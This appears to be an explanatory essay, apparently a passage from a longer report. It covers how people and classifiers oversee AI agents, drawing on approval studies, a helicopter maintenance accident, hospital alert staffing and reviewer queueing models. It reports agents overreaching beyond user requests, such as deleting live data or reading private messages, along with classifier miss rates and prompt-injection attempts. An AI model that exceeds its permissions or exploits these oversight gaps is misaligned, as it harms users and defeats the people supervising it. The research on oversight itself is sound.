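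The testers also lacked the main advantage a user has over a classifier, which is knowing what she meant. The programmer with the old branches knows whether she wanted to delete the team's copies, but someone paid to work on an unfamiliar project doesn't. That knowledge was also less necessary in the experiment because the commands were clearly dangerous. The experiment therefore used the kind of case that a classifier should handle best and where people's knowledge of the task helps least.

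Each session had only one planted command, so the study can't show how people change after catching one, or whether a few testers would have caught nearly all such commands while the rest caught none. Differences between testers matter to a deployer because it might be able to choose its overseers. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so some of the 143 catches may have been luck.

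Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, drawn from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

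These sessions involved real projects, but nobody assigned the users to one mode or the other. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they follow that advice, the manual sessions will contain more work that could cause serious harm, and could look worse even if manual review were just as good. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, so the percentages depend on what the safety systems flagged in each mode. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support.

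### People who refused more often

In an independent experiment with a different kind of agent, people did much better. Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions.

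Yan's participants had no stake in the outcome either, so the lack of one can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. Several other differences might explain it. Yan described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. The session had only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so participants had good reason to keep checking, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command in a whole session. The harms were also milder, and participants may have disagreed about some of them. Most (88%) let the assistant phone the airport, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

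The two catch rates can't be compared directly, but Yan's result is strong evidence that people can judge an agent's actions one at a time reasonably well when the requests are few, readable and often wrong. A long-running coding agent instead makes many requests, which are hard to read and rarely wrong.

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one, a model let 8 harmless actions run and showed participants the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who saw all 18 prompts, though the difference could easily be chance. By the previous section's reasoning, fewer false alarms should have made people more attentive, but 18 prompts may not have caused much fatigue in the first place.

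In the other version, participants set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for people without rules. The group with rules blocked about 40% of all overreach, the worst result of the three groups. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

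The experiment can't show why people who had asked to be consulted then approved actions more often. Choosing "ask me" feels cautious, but it protects people only if the later answer is a good one. All three groups reported similarly high control, so a deployer can't learn much about how well its oversight works by asking overseers whether they feel in control.

### What the classifier misses

If a classifier replaces most approval prompts, its errors limit how safe the system can be. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. This is an advantage over a human overseer who relies on the agent's summary.

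It works in two stages. A fast filter checks each action and errs towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons about any action the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this trade-off, described in the previous section, so that people would not switch the system off in annoyance.

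Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier's weak point is therefore judging what the user intended, which the user knows best.

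Later versions may be better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks and found that its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. But performance depends heavily on the cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version missed 81% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They note that their workload was very different from Anthropic's, so the results don't contradict each other. Deployers still shouldn't expect an 89% catch rate, especially if their staff tend to give vague instructions.

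In a blog post responding to Anthropic's results, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He was more worried about outsiders who hide instructions in material the agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause serious harm.

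That approach has the advantage of not relying on a person's or a model's judgement at the moment of action. But it makes the agent less useful, since an agent that can't reach the live database can't repair it either. When the agent needs such access, a person or a system still has to check its actions.

Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its earlier post, it said auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. This advice fits poorly with the finding that people missed 86% of dangerous commands, unless "careful" is read as a strict condition. It makes sense for an engineer who knows the system, expects trouble and has chosen to slow down, but much less sense as a rule that sends every production command to whoever is on shift.

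Some deployers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. At the healthcare company Garner Health, a manager has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Nobody has measured how many errors these manual checks catch.

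### What to put in front of a person

As users gain experience, they seem to approve actions one by one less often, whatever the deployer intends. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of Anthropic's research on millions of interactions, reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's researchers conclude that requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits."

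However, the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed interrupted agents mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Users who watch an agent instead of approving each action may therefore steer its work well but do little to prevent rare, serious harm.

Developers say they want to make fewer, larger decisions. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often coding agents ask for input, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and 2 preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to stop before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

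People can judge plans using what they already know. The programmer with the old branches may not be able to parse a deletion pattern, but she can read "delete 14 branches on the team server" and object. Her answer would also settle whether she consents, which is the question the classifier most often gets wrong. But after approving a plan, developers often treat it as a record of what the agent did. "I don't care what it does in between," one told Dhanorkar and colleagues. Approving a plan therefore protects people only if something else, such as a classifier, compares the agent's actions with it.

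Reviewing finished work in batches interrupts people least. At Nuro, an agent that started at 10 p.m. had three sets of proposed code changes ready by morning, and an engineer could reject any of them before they took effect. But in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write. Batch review also covers only the finished work, so reviewers need a record of the agent's actions to see what it did along the way. Only 20% of these developers logged or audited agents' actions.

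Later review comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. These seem to be rare, as only 0.8% of agent actions in Anthropic's research appeared irreversible. If the same rate held for a particular deployer, its agent would need approval for about 8 of every 1,000 actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that each prompt state whether the action can be reversed and how, since deleting a file with a backup is quite different from deleting the only copy.

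Someone first has to sort the actions correctly. When Yan used a language model to sort agents' tools by their consequences, a rule against a given type of action would not have stopped 14% of the tools it should have covered. A fixed list is more predictable where the dangerous actions are known in advance. Engineers at Nuro forbid some of them, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

None of these studies measured whether people catch more when an agent asks them only about irreversible actions. Anthropic's early-session figure of 17% gives some reason to doubt it, because those testers had not yet seen many prompts. Yan's 60% is more encouraging, because those participants could understand what they were approving. A deployer that reduces the number of prompts should therefore use some of the time saved to make each one readable, stating the consequence in plain words and including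 the evidence needed to check it.

Fewer prompts also mean that the user will have been away for longer when one arrives. Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so the user who gets that prompt may have been doing something else for an hour. If the agent is running as a background job with no screen to show a prompt on, the software ends the run instead.

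## How a warning reaches someone who can act on it

A correct warning can prevent harm only if someone who can act on it receives it, understands it and has enough time to respond. Aviation has unusually detailed evidence of how this goes wrong, because official investigators reconstruct accidents hour by hour. In December 2016, the monitoring system on a North Sea helicopter detected a failing part the day before the crew lost control. *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traces what happened to that warning.

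### The evening before the flight

The helicopter, registered as G-WNSR, carried oil and gas workers from Aberdeen to offshore platforms. Its sensors recorded vibration, which can show that a part is wearing out. One measure covered the tail rotor gearbox, including a bearing in the mechanism that lets pilots control which way the helicopter points. Software compared the vibration with this helicopter's normal level, set at 1, against a limit of 1.75. On 27 December the measure exceeded the limit for the first time, and by the end of the day's flying it had reached about 17.

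That evening the shift supervisor put a licensed engineer, whom the AAIB calls Engineer A, in charge of the helicopter. Engineer A had just spent an hour away from work with the police, who had called him about an attempted break-in at his garage. The police reported that he seemed upset, but his colleagues assumed the matter was closed.

Engineer A started with the vibration data, as he usually did, in case it pointed to extra work. The main program showed nothing wrong. He then opened a separate tool for the tail gearbox. This tool drew a chart with a red line at the limit but didn't raise alerts, so the engineer had to notice any point above the line.

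The red line was much lower on the chart than usual. Engineer A had never seen a reading over the limit before, but he knew from his training that the chart rescaled to fit the data, so a low line suggested a very high point somewhere. That point was almost invisible because the chart covered 82 days and the highest readings came from the last hour, which took up about 0.05% of its width.

Engineer A asked a colleague, Engineer B, to look. Both tried to zoom in and couldn't, so they began to suspect a software fault, and Engineer B went back to his own work. Engineer A was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor before signing the helicopter off. He finished the maintenance, checked the safety-critical work in person and returned to the computer at about 11:45 p.m. By then he had forgotten about the chart, and he released the helicopter for flight.

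The next morning the helicopter flew to the Elgin platform. The system took 12 readings from the gearbox on the way, and the last nine were over the limit, but the pilots couldn't see the readings. As they lifted off from Elgin, the helicopter swung 45 degrees to the right. The commander landed and tried again. This time the controls responded normally, and the commander concluded that the wind had caused the swing. Five minutes later, about four feet above the next platform, the crew lost control of the tail rotor. The helicopter landed heavily, turned through about 180 degrees and stopped near the edge of the deck.

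None of the 11 people on board was hurt. The AAIB concluded that if control had failed earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have come down uncontrolled in the sea.

A support team in Norway reviewed the previous day's data that morning and found the high readings. They called Aberdeen at 1:11 p.m., almost four and a half hours after the accident. Engineer A was off duty. His managers asked him to come in, and he remembered the chart on the way.

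### Where the warning got stuck

The sensors had recorded the fault, and a trained engineer had noticed something odd the same evening. Most of what went wrong was in the steps needed to turn those observations into a decision to keep the helicopter on the ground.

The first obstacle was how the software displayed the readings. The manufacturer had added the gearbox tool in 2007, after an earlier bearing problem, and the main program was too old to include it. Engineers therefore used one program that flagged high readings and another in which they had to find high readings themselves. A newer program listed every reading over its limit on the first page. The helicopter's operator had been trying it out since 2015, but its engineers kept using the old software while they waited for the manufacturer to revise the maintenance manual. The manufacturer did so in March 2017, three months after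 the accident.

The two old programs also handled the mouse differently. In the main one, an engineer could zoom in by dragging a box either down and to the right or up and to the right. In the gearbox tool, dragging up and to the right zoomed out, or did nothing if the whole chart was already showing. The user guide described only dragging down and to the right, and nobody had documented the difference between the programs. The operator's three-day course, taught by an outside contractor, covered the method in the guide but not this difference. Engineer A had passed the course 15 months earlier. A display that flagged the reading would have made the zoom unnecessary, though a longer course might also have helped.

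The operator's written flowchart for reviewing vibration data left out the gearbox check. The omission made no difference that night, because engineers routinely did the check anyway and Engineer A did it too. It would have mattered more with a newcomer who followed the flowchart exactly. Investigations often find faults that are worth fixing but didn't cause the accident.

Engineer A's options for acting on his doubts mattered more. Engineers were supposed to tell the team in Norway when they found an alert, and technical support was available at all hours. But he had only a strange chart and a theory about a software fault, not a confirmed alert, so he asked the person at the next computer and then relied on his memory. A rule that engineers must call support whenever they can't interpret a reading would have required only a phone call.

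The automatic review in Norway was a good second chance, and it worked, but the operator had scheduled it for the next day without requiring it before the next flight. The data went to Norway at the end of each day and the helicopter stood in a hangar overnight, so someone could have looked at the data during those hours.

More frequent checks would have been of limited help. British rules allowed up to 25 flying hours between downloads of vibration data, and this operator had set its own limit of five. The bearing failed about four hours after its first high reading. In two earlier accidents involving a different helicopter model, the corresponding times were 4.62 and 4.75 hours. Even under the operator's stricter limit, a fault that began just after a download could therefore lead to failure before the next one.

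The pilots had the last chance to stop, but they had no access to the vibration system's readings. In flight, the system could warn them only that its memory card was nearly full.

Changing the limit wouldn't have helped. In 2015 the manufacturer had raised it from 1.75 to 2.5 for users of the newer program, to reduce false alerts, and it went back to 1.75 after the accident. A reading of 17 was far above both. The manufacturer also found that no other limit on this measure would have given an earlier warning, but that new ways of analysing the same vibration data would have given just over 16 flying hours' warning. That would have covered at least three of the operator's five-hour intervals, giving someone several more chances to notice.

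But this tool's alerts were often wrong. After the accident, operators removed the shafts that held these bearings from 19 helicopters, ten of them because the reading was above 1.75. Only one of the 19 bearings had unusual wear. At most one of the ten alerts therefore pointed to a worn bearing, so the engineer wasn't unreasonable to suspect a false alarm. His mistake was to release the helicopter without resolving the question.

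### The dispute over warning the pilots

The operator corrected its flowchart within a month and began requiring a second licensed engineer to check the work before each release. The manufacturer reminded users how to zoom and moved them to the newer program. These changes make an engineer at the base more likely to find a high reading, but they don't help a crew whose helicopter develops a fault between platforms.

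The AAIB therefore recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require near-real-time analysis of vibration data, and that crews be able to see any high reading at least before take-off and after landing. The AAIB judged that this would have given G-WNSR's crew at least two chances to abandon the flight safely. The second would have been on the Elgin platform, just after the helicopter had swung round for no clear reason.

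EASA refused in February 2025, almost seven years later. According to *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, the AAIB's record of the responses, updated in January 2026, EASA argued that it is very difficult to make such a system reliable enough to tell pilots to land immediately. An emergency landing at sea is dangerous, so a false alarm could cause an accident. EASA preferred to prevent such failures through better-designed parts. It allowed but didn't require manufacturers to offer cockpit warnings for less drastic actions, such as landing as soon as practicable. The group that drew up the rules, made up of EASA and the manufacturers of large helicopters, considered a requirement unjustified and "potentially counterproductive".

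The AAIB replied that it had left out warnings in flight for this reason. It rated EASA's response "Not Adequate" and closed the matter because the agency planned no further action.

The AAIB has the better argument, because the recommendation concerned pilots on a deck, who can stay there, and most of EASA's stated reasons concern pilots in the air. EASA's caution might still be partly justified. If nine in ten alerts are false, many helicopters will be stranded on platforms with no engineer to inspect them. Showing pilots only extreme readings would strand fewer helicopters, and 17 was extreme by any standard.

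The two bodies came closer to agreeing on a second recommendation, for research into taking readings more often. The tail gearbox sensor on G-WNSR collected data for only about 2% of the time in cruise. EASA first planned such research, then decided in December 2025 that it wouldn't be an effective way to improve safety. It said that modern systems can complete a full set of readings in a few minutes, and that the main difficulty is needing steady flight to get valid data. The AAIB accepted this answer.

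### How often the organisation is to blame

When the AAIB visited the Aberdeen operator, it found calm, spacious offices and a well-planned shift pattern that had given staff Christmas Day and Boxing Day off. Warnings can probably get lost in most organisations if they can get lost in one this orderly.

In *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, a review for Australia's transport safety investigators, Hobbs (2008) argues that engineers' errors often have organisational causes. For example, an Eastern Airlines flight from Miami in 1983 lost all three engines because engineers had fitted parts without the rubber seals that keep oil in. The crew restarted one engine and landed. The airline had had 12 incidents involving the same seals and parts in the previous 20 months. Each time, management blamed the engineers rather than the procedure and responded with discipline and training,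 even though the repeated incidents should have shown that this wasn't working.

Disciplining people for errors also makes it harder for an organisation to learn about them. In a 1998 survey of Australian maintenance engineers that Hobbs cites, over 60% said they had corrected a colleague's error without recording it, to spare the colleague possible punishment. These corrections made individual aircraft safer, but the people who could have changed the procedure got no warning.

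Key, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance*, reviewed over 200 sources for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They report that supervision played a part in about 60% of maintenance-related events, and wider organisational problems in 14% to 27%. Another analysis they cite gives 44% for the two combined, which is hard to reconcile with 60% for supervision alone. The studies used different databases and categories, so the figures suggest that these factors often contribute, but don't establish a precise rate.

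A more serious problem with such percentages is that they come from jobs that went wrong. In surveys that Key and colleagues cite, 75% to 80% of maintenance staff believed they couldn't finish on time if they followed every procedure. If time pressure is that common, it will turn up in most accident investigations whether or not it caused the accident. To know how much it matters, researchers would also have to measure it on jobs that ended well.

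The same caution applies to G-WNSR. Nobody knows how often engineers in Aberdeen spotted something odd, made a mental note and remembered it. The case also can't show what share of warnings the operator normally caught. The AAIB's explanation of why Engineer A forgot is partly inference too. It thinks he was absorbed in checking the helicopter, and that the thought of going home may have reminded him of the break-in.

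No one has found out why the bearing failed. The damage destroyed the evidence, and the manufacturer couldn't reproduce the failure in tests. The organisation's gaps therefore explain only why the helicopter took off with a faulty bearing. That explanation is fairly secure, because the AAIB says the operator would have replaced the bearing before the next flight if anyone had identified the high readings.

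### When a second check is independent

A second person's check is a common remedy after an error, and Key and colleagues recommend a "second set of eyes" for tasks prone to mistakes. In the G-WNSR case, Engineer B provided that check but also missed the high reading, after looking at the same chart and trying to zoom in. Each engineer's failure to find the reading made the other more confident that there was nothing to find, which the AAIB calls mutual reinforcement.

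A second engineer catches fewer of the first one's misses when both miss faults for the same reason. Suppose two engineers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. But if half of the first engineer's misses happen because the screen doesn't show the fault, the second engineer will miss all of those and 20% of the rest. Then 12% of faults get past both, three times as many.

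Similarly, at Eastern Airlines, one engineer fitted the parts to the two wing engines and another fitted the part to the tail engine. They worked separately, but both assumed that a part with a "serviceable" tag came with its seal, so all three engines had the same fault.

The clearest example of a failed second inspection in Hobbs is Air Midwest flight 5481, which crashed after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, in January 2003, killing all 21 people on board. The aircraft was overloaded and its load was too far back. Maintenance staff had also adjusted the control cables wrongly, so the pilots had only about half the normal ability to push the nose down. The engineer was doing this job for the first time, and the inspector who signed the duplicate inspection was also training him. Both misunderstood the manual and thought they could skip part of the procedure. One skipped step, comparing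 the position of the control surface with a reading from the flight data recorder, might have revealed the mistake.

The inspector moved the control surface by hand and judged its travel to be within limits, but he had no source of information that didn't depend on the shared misunderstanding. Five weeks after the crash, the manufacturer added a test in which one engineer moves the controls while another measures how far the surface travels. Hobbs ranks such functional checks above duplicate inspections, and ranks physical designs that make an error impossible above both. However, staff can skip functional checks, and over 30% of airline maintenance staff in one survey admitted skipping a required one in the previous year.

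By this standard, the review in Norway was the best check G-WNSR had, because the reviewers hadn't looked at the screen with Engineer A or heard his theory about a software fault. But their review came too late, and Engineer B, who was available in time, wasn't independent. The operator's new rule adds another engineer at the base, which should catch ordinary slips. How well it catches misreadings of a confusing display depends on whether the second engineer looks at the data afresh or asks the first one what he found.

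A second reviewer of an AI agent's work, whether a person or another model, is in Engineer B's position if they read only the agent's summary. It is better to check the bank statement, the database or the test results.

### Getting an agent's warnings to the right person

Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare supplier payments, which go out at 6 a.m. At 7 p.m. the evening before, a monitor detects that the agent has changed one supplier's bank details based on an email. If the company works as the helicopter operator did, the change appears on a dashboard, a clerk finds it odd and means to mention it, and the fraud team looks at it at 10 a.m., four hours after the payment went out.

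The company could start by sending the warning to a named person, such as the finance manager on duty, and then to a named deputy if she doesn't respond within an hour. A shared inbox is worse because everyone can assume that someone else has dealt with the warning. Hobbs quotes a report from two engineers who sent off an aircraft with a steering pin still in place, each believing that the other had removed it. The named person also needs the power to hold the payment, or she will have to pass the warning on to someone who can.

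The warning also needs a deadline, which should depend on when the harm would happen rather than the reviewer's normal hours. The total time to detect the problem, deliver the warning, judge it and act must be shorter than the time until the action takes effect. Here the manager has 11 hours, minus the time needed to call the supplier on a number the company already had. On the helicopter G-WNSR, detection and delivery alone took 3.5 of the 5 operating hours between the first high reading and the accident, because the data stayed on board until the helicopter returned to Aberdeen.

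Agents make this harder because many of their actions take effect in under a second, before a warning can reach anyone, however well the company routes it. The software has to hold those actions until someone answers.

The organisation has to decide what happens when nobody acts on a warning. In Aberdeen, an unexplained reading didn't stop the helicopter from flying. If the default had been to keep it in the hangar until someone had explained the chart, Engineer A could have forgotten his mental note without putting anyone in danger. In the payment example, the same default would hold the transfer to the changed account past 6 a.m. while all the others went out as usual. The drawback is that one supplier would be paid late, or many suppliers if the monitor is often wrong.

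Stopping isn't always safe, as EASA pointed out about helicopters over the sea. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it in a worse state than if it had carried on. A deployer can largely avoid this by choosing in advance points where the agent can safely wait, such as before the move begins or after each complete batch. These points serve the same purpose as the platforms where the AAIB wanted pilots to see their warnings, but a deployer can usually create more of them, while a helicopter has to reach the next deck.

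Finally, doubts need to go into a written record as soon as they arise. G-WNSR had no unfinished work that night, so Engineer A had no handover conversation with the next shift. The AAIB thinks that discussing the helicopter's status with someone would probably have reminded him of the chart. Hobbs describes a 1991 accident in Texas in which one shift removed screws from an aircraft's tail and did not record that it had started the job. The next shift signed the aircraft back into service without the screws, and 14 people died.

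One study cited by Key and colleagues found that handovers were involved in 51% of communication errors in maintenance. The research they review favours handing over both face to face and in writing, ideally with a checklist, and covering problems and concerns as well as completed tasks. Hobbs adds that a handover should cover possible solutions and what the outgoing shift intended to do next.

The clerk's entry for the payment might read: "Bank details changed today after an email. Couldn't confirm with supplier, office closed. Call before releasing." The entry should link to the original email and the log of what the agent did. It should also keep the payment on hold until a named person closes the entry, so that the next shift can't overlook the note.

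The evidence for these rules comes from aviation accidents, not from trials with agents. A deployer can still test them easily by sending a harmless fake warning at 7 p.m. and checking who, if anyone, has dealt with it by 6 a.m.

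## How many people oversight needs and what they cost

A rule that holds a payment until a named person responds only helps if that person is on duty and has time to review the payment. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, pays to have people available in this way in its hospitals. Its Advance Alert Monitor gives an idea of what it costs to keep someone ready for warnings that come about twice a day.

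### A nurse with no patients of her own

Every hour, software in Kaiser's 21 Northern California hospitals estimates how likely each ward patient is to die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%. During a pilot at two hospitals, ward staff could see the scores on their screens. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser removed those displays when it expanded the programme, and sent the alerts to a team of remote nurses instead. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart and phones a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the doctor. The remote nurse later checks the chart to make sure the hospital has followed up.

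The model behind the alerts is only moderately accurate. Its sensitivity is 49%, so it misses about half of the patients who deteriorate. Its C statistic is 0.82, which means that it scores a patient who will deteriorate higher than one who won't 82% of the time. A patient who only just reaches the alert threshold has about an 8% chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours.

Kaiser extended the programme to its other 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. This let Escobar et al. (2020) compare patients who set off an alert at hospitals already using the programme with patients who would have set one off at hospitals not yet using it. After the team adjusted for differences such as age and severity of illness, patients at the active hospitals were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).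 The team estimates that this meant 520 fewer deaths a year. Patients who never set off an alert did no worse, so the extra attention doesn't seem to have come at their expense.

Kaiser didn't randomise patients, and it decided the order in which most hospitals started on practical grounds. The study tested the model, hidden scores, remote screening, rapid response and palliative care as a package, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from staffing. Escobar's team found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and couldn't rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. Still, two studies the team cites suggest that alerts alone may achieve little. In one, frontline nurses largely ignored an automated score, and deaths didn't fall. In the other, a much smaller randomised trial, alerts to clinicians shortened hospital stays but didn't reduce deaths.

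Kaiser assigns the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses to each hospital, according to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023). A week has 168 hours and a full-time nurse works about 40 of them, so 4.2 posts keep one nurse on duty around the clock. The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or about two a day at each, so each hospital pays for more than 11 hours of nursing time per alert.

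Most of that money pays for nurses to be available. They have no regular patients, so they can respond without leaving anyone else unattended, and they have to act on each alert within three hours. AHRQ reports that they comply over 90% of the time. Between alerts they make rounds of high-risk patients, so only part of their cost is due to the alerts. The remote team is an additional cost, however, and Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Annual 2017* (2018) describes its members as critical-care nurses with master's degrees or higher. Kaiser can spread the remote team's cost over 21 hospitals, which Escobar's team warns may not be feasible elsewhere.

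The programme could still be good value. The 19 hospitals in the study would have about 80 rapid-response posts in total at this staffing level. If the programme caused the whole difference in deaths, it prevented six or seven deaths a year per post.

### From requests to reviewers

Two alerts a day would never fill a nurse's shift, so Kaiser's staffing depends on the hours it has to cover. With AI agents, the number of requests usually matters more:

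reviewers on duty = (requests per hour × minutes per request) / (60 × target utilisation)

Target utilisation is the share of a reviewer's time on duty that the deployer plans to fill with reviews. It has to be well below 100%, because people need breaks and requests arrive in bursts. Studies of people controlling several drones suggest a target of about 70%. Operators did worse when they were busy more than about 70% of the time or less than about 40%.

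Suppose a company runs 40 agents around the clock, each agent asks for approval six times an hour, and a reviewer needs two minutes per request. That makes 240 requests an hour, or 480 minutes of work. At 70% utilisation, each reviewer does 42 minutes of reviewing an hour, so the company needs 12 reviewers on duty at any time (480 / 42 = 11.4, rounded up). Covering each reviewer position all week takes 4.2 full-time posts, as at Kaiser, so the company needs about 50 posts, which few companies would pay for to oversee 40 agents.

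If the company sends only one request in ten to a person, the work falls to 48 minutes an hour. The formula gives 1.1 reviewers, which rounds up to 2 on duty and about 8 posts. Fixed rules or an automated classifier must filter out the other nine. As with a higher alert threshold, reviewers see fewer harmful actions but can give each case more attention.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which sending selected cases to people improved the detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% over checking everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This single comparison at one setting shows that selective review can work better than checking everything, but deployers can't use it to predict how much improvement they would get.

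The number of requests may also grow after launch. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of developers and coding agents, assumes that agents ask for help more often as shortcuts and unfixed problems build up in the code. If that is right, a team that can handle the requests in the first month could be too small by the end of the year.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the deployer should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In the example, two reviewers at 70% utilisation can handle 42 requests an hour. The software could start pausing agents above that number, so that reviewers don't start approving faster when requests suddenly rise.

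### How waiting grows

Planning for 70% can look wasteful, because it leaves almost a third of the reviewers' time free. But waits grow very quickly as that free time disappears. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average time a task waits before someone starts on it:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is utilisation, m is the average time a task takes, and c² measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). The table applies the formula to a single reviewer who averages two minutes per request, with c² set to 1.

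| Share of time busy | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 3 hours 18 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's utilisation from 70% to 95% gets about a third more work done but makes each request wait eight times as long.

Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue, because each request goes to whoever is free first. The standard formula for such teams gives an average wait of about 4 seconds with the 12 reviewers in the example. With 9 reviewers the average would be over a minute, and with 8 the queue would keep growing. In practice, an agent that stops while it waits sends no new requests, so the queue would level off with some agents idle.

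The company should round 1.1 reviewers up to 2 to keep waits short. By the same arithmetic, one person handling 24 requests an hour would be busy 80% of the time, and requests would wait 8 minutes on average. A second person would cut the average wait to about 23 seconds.

Uneven task times also lengthen queues. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, people take an hour on average to do a task themselves. With AI, they spend half an hour reviewing a draft, but they miss an error in 15% of drafts, and fixing it later takes more than two hours. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula shows the average wait rising from 33 minutes without AI to 42 minutes with it, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. In this example, AI shortens the wait only when the team would be busy more than about three quarters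 of the time without it.

A long queue can also make the checks themselves worse. When every extra minute on one draft delays all the others, a reviewer has good reason to check only the drafts that look risky. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer skips any draft whose apparent risk of error is below

π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss from a missed error. As the queue grows, θ rises, and so does the risk the reviewer will let through. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the cut-off rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore skips more of the moderately risky drafts just when risky drafts are arriving more often.

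Breaks and reminders wouldn't help this reviewer, who is neither tired nor careless. The result comes from a model with made-up inputs, and nobody has tested it on people who review agents. Still, it gives deployers a reason not to treat a short queue as proof that they have enough staff, because reviewers may be keeping it short by checking less.

Time in the queue also counts against the deadline for acting on a warning. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, treats requests to people as a queue that needs staff, and counts oversight as failed if the wait is longer than the time left to reverse the action. Even an eight-minute wait is too long for an email that the sender can recall for only 30 seconds.

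### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers approach staffing from the other direction, by asking how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by how long a person can neglect it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, turned the idea into an equation based on activity time, which is how long a robot stays usefully active for each instruction, and interaction time, which is how long a person spends giving one:

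fan-out = activity time / interaction time

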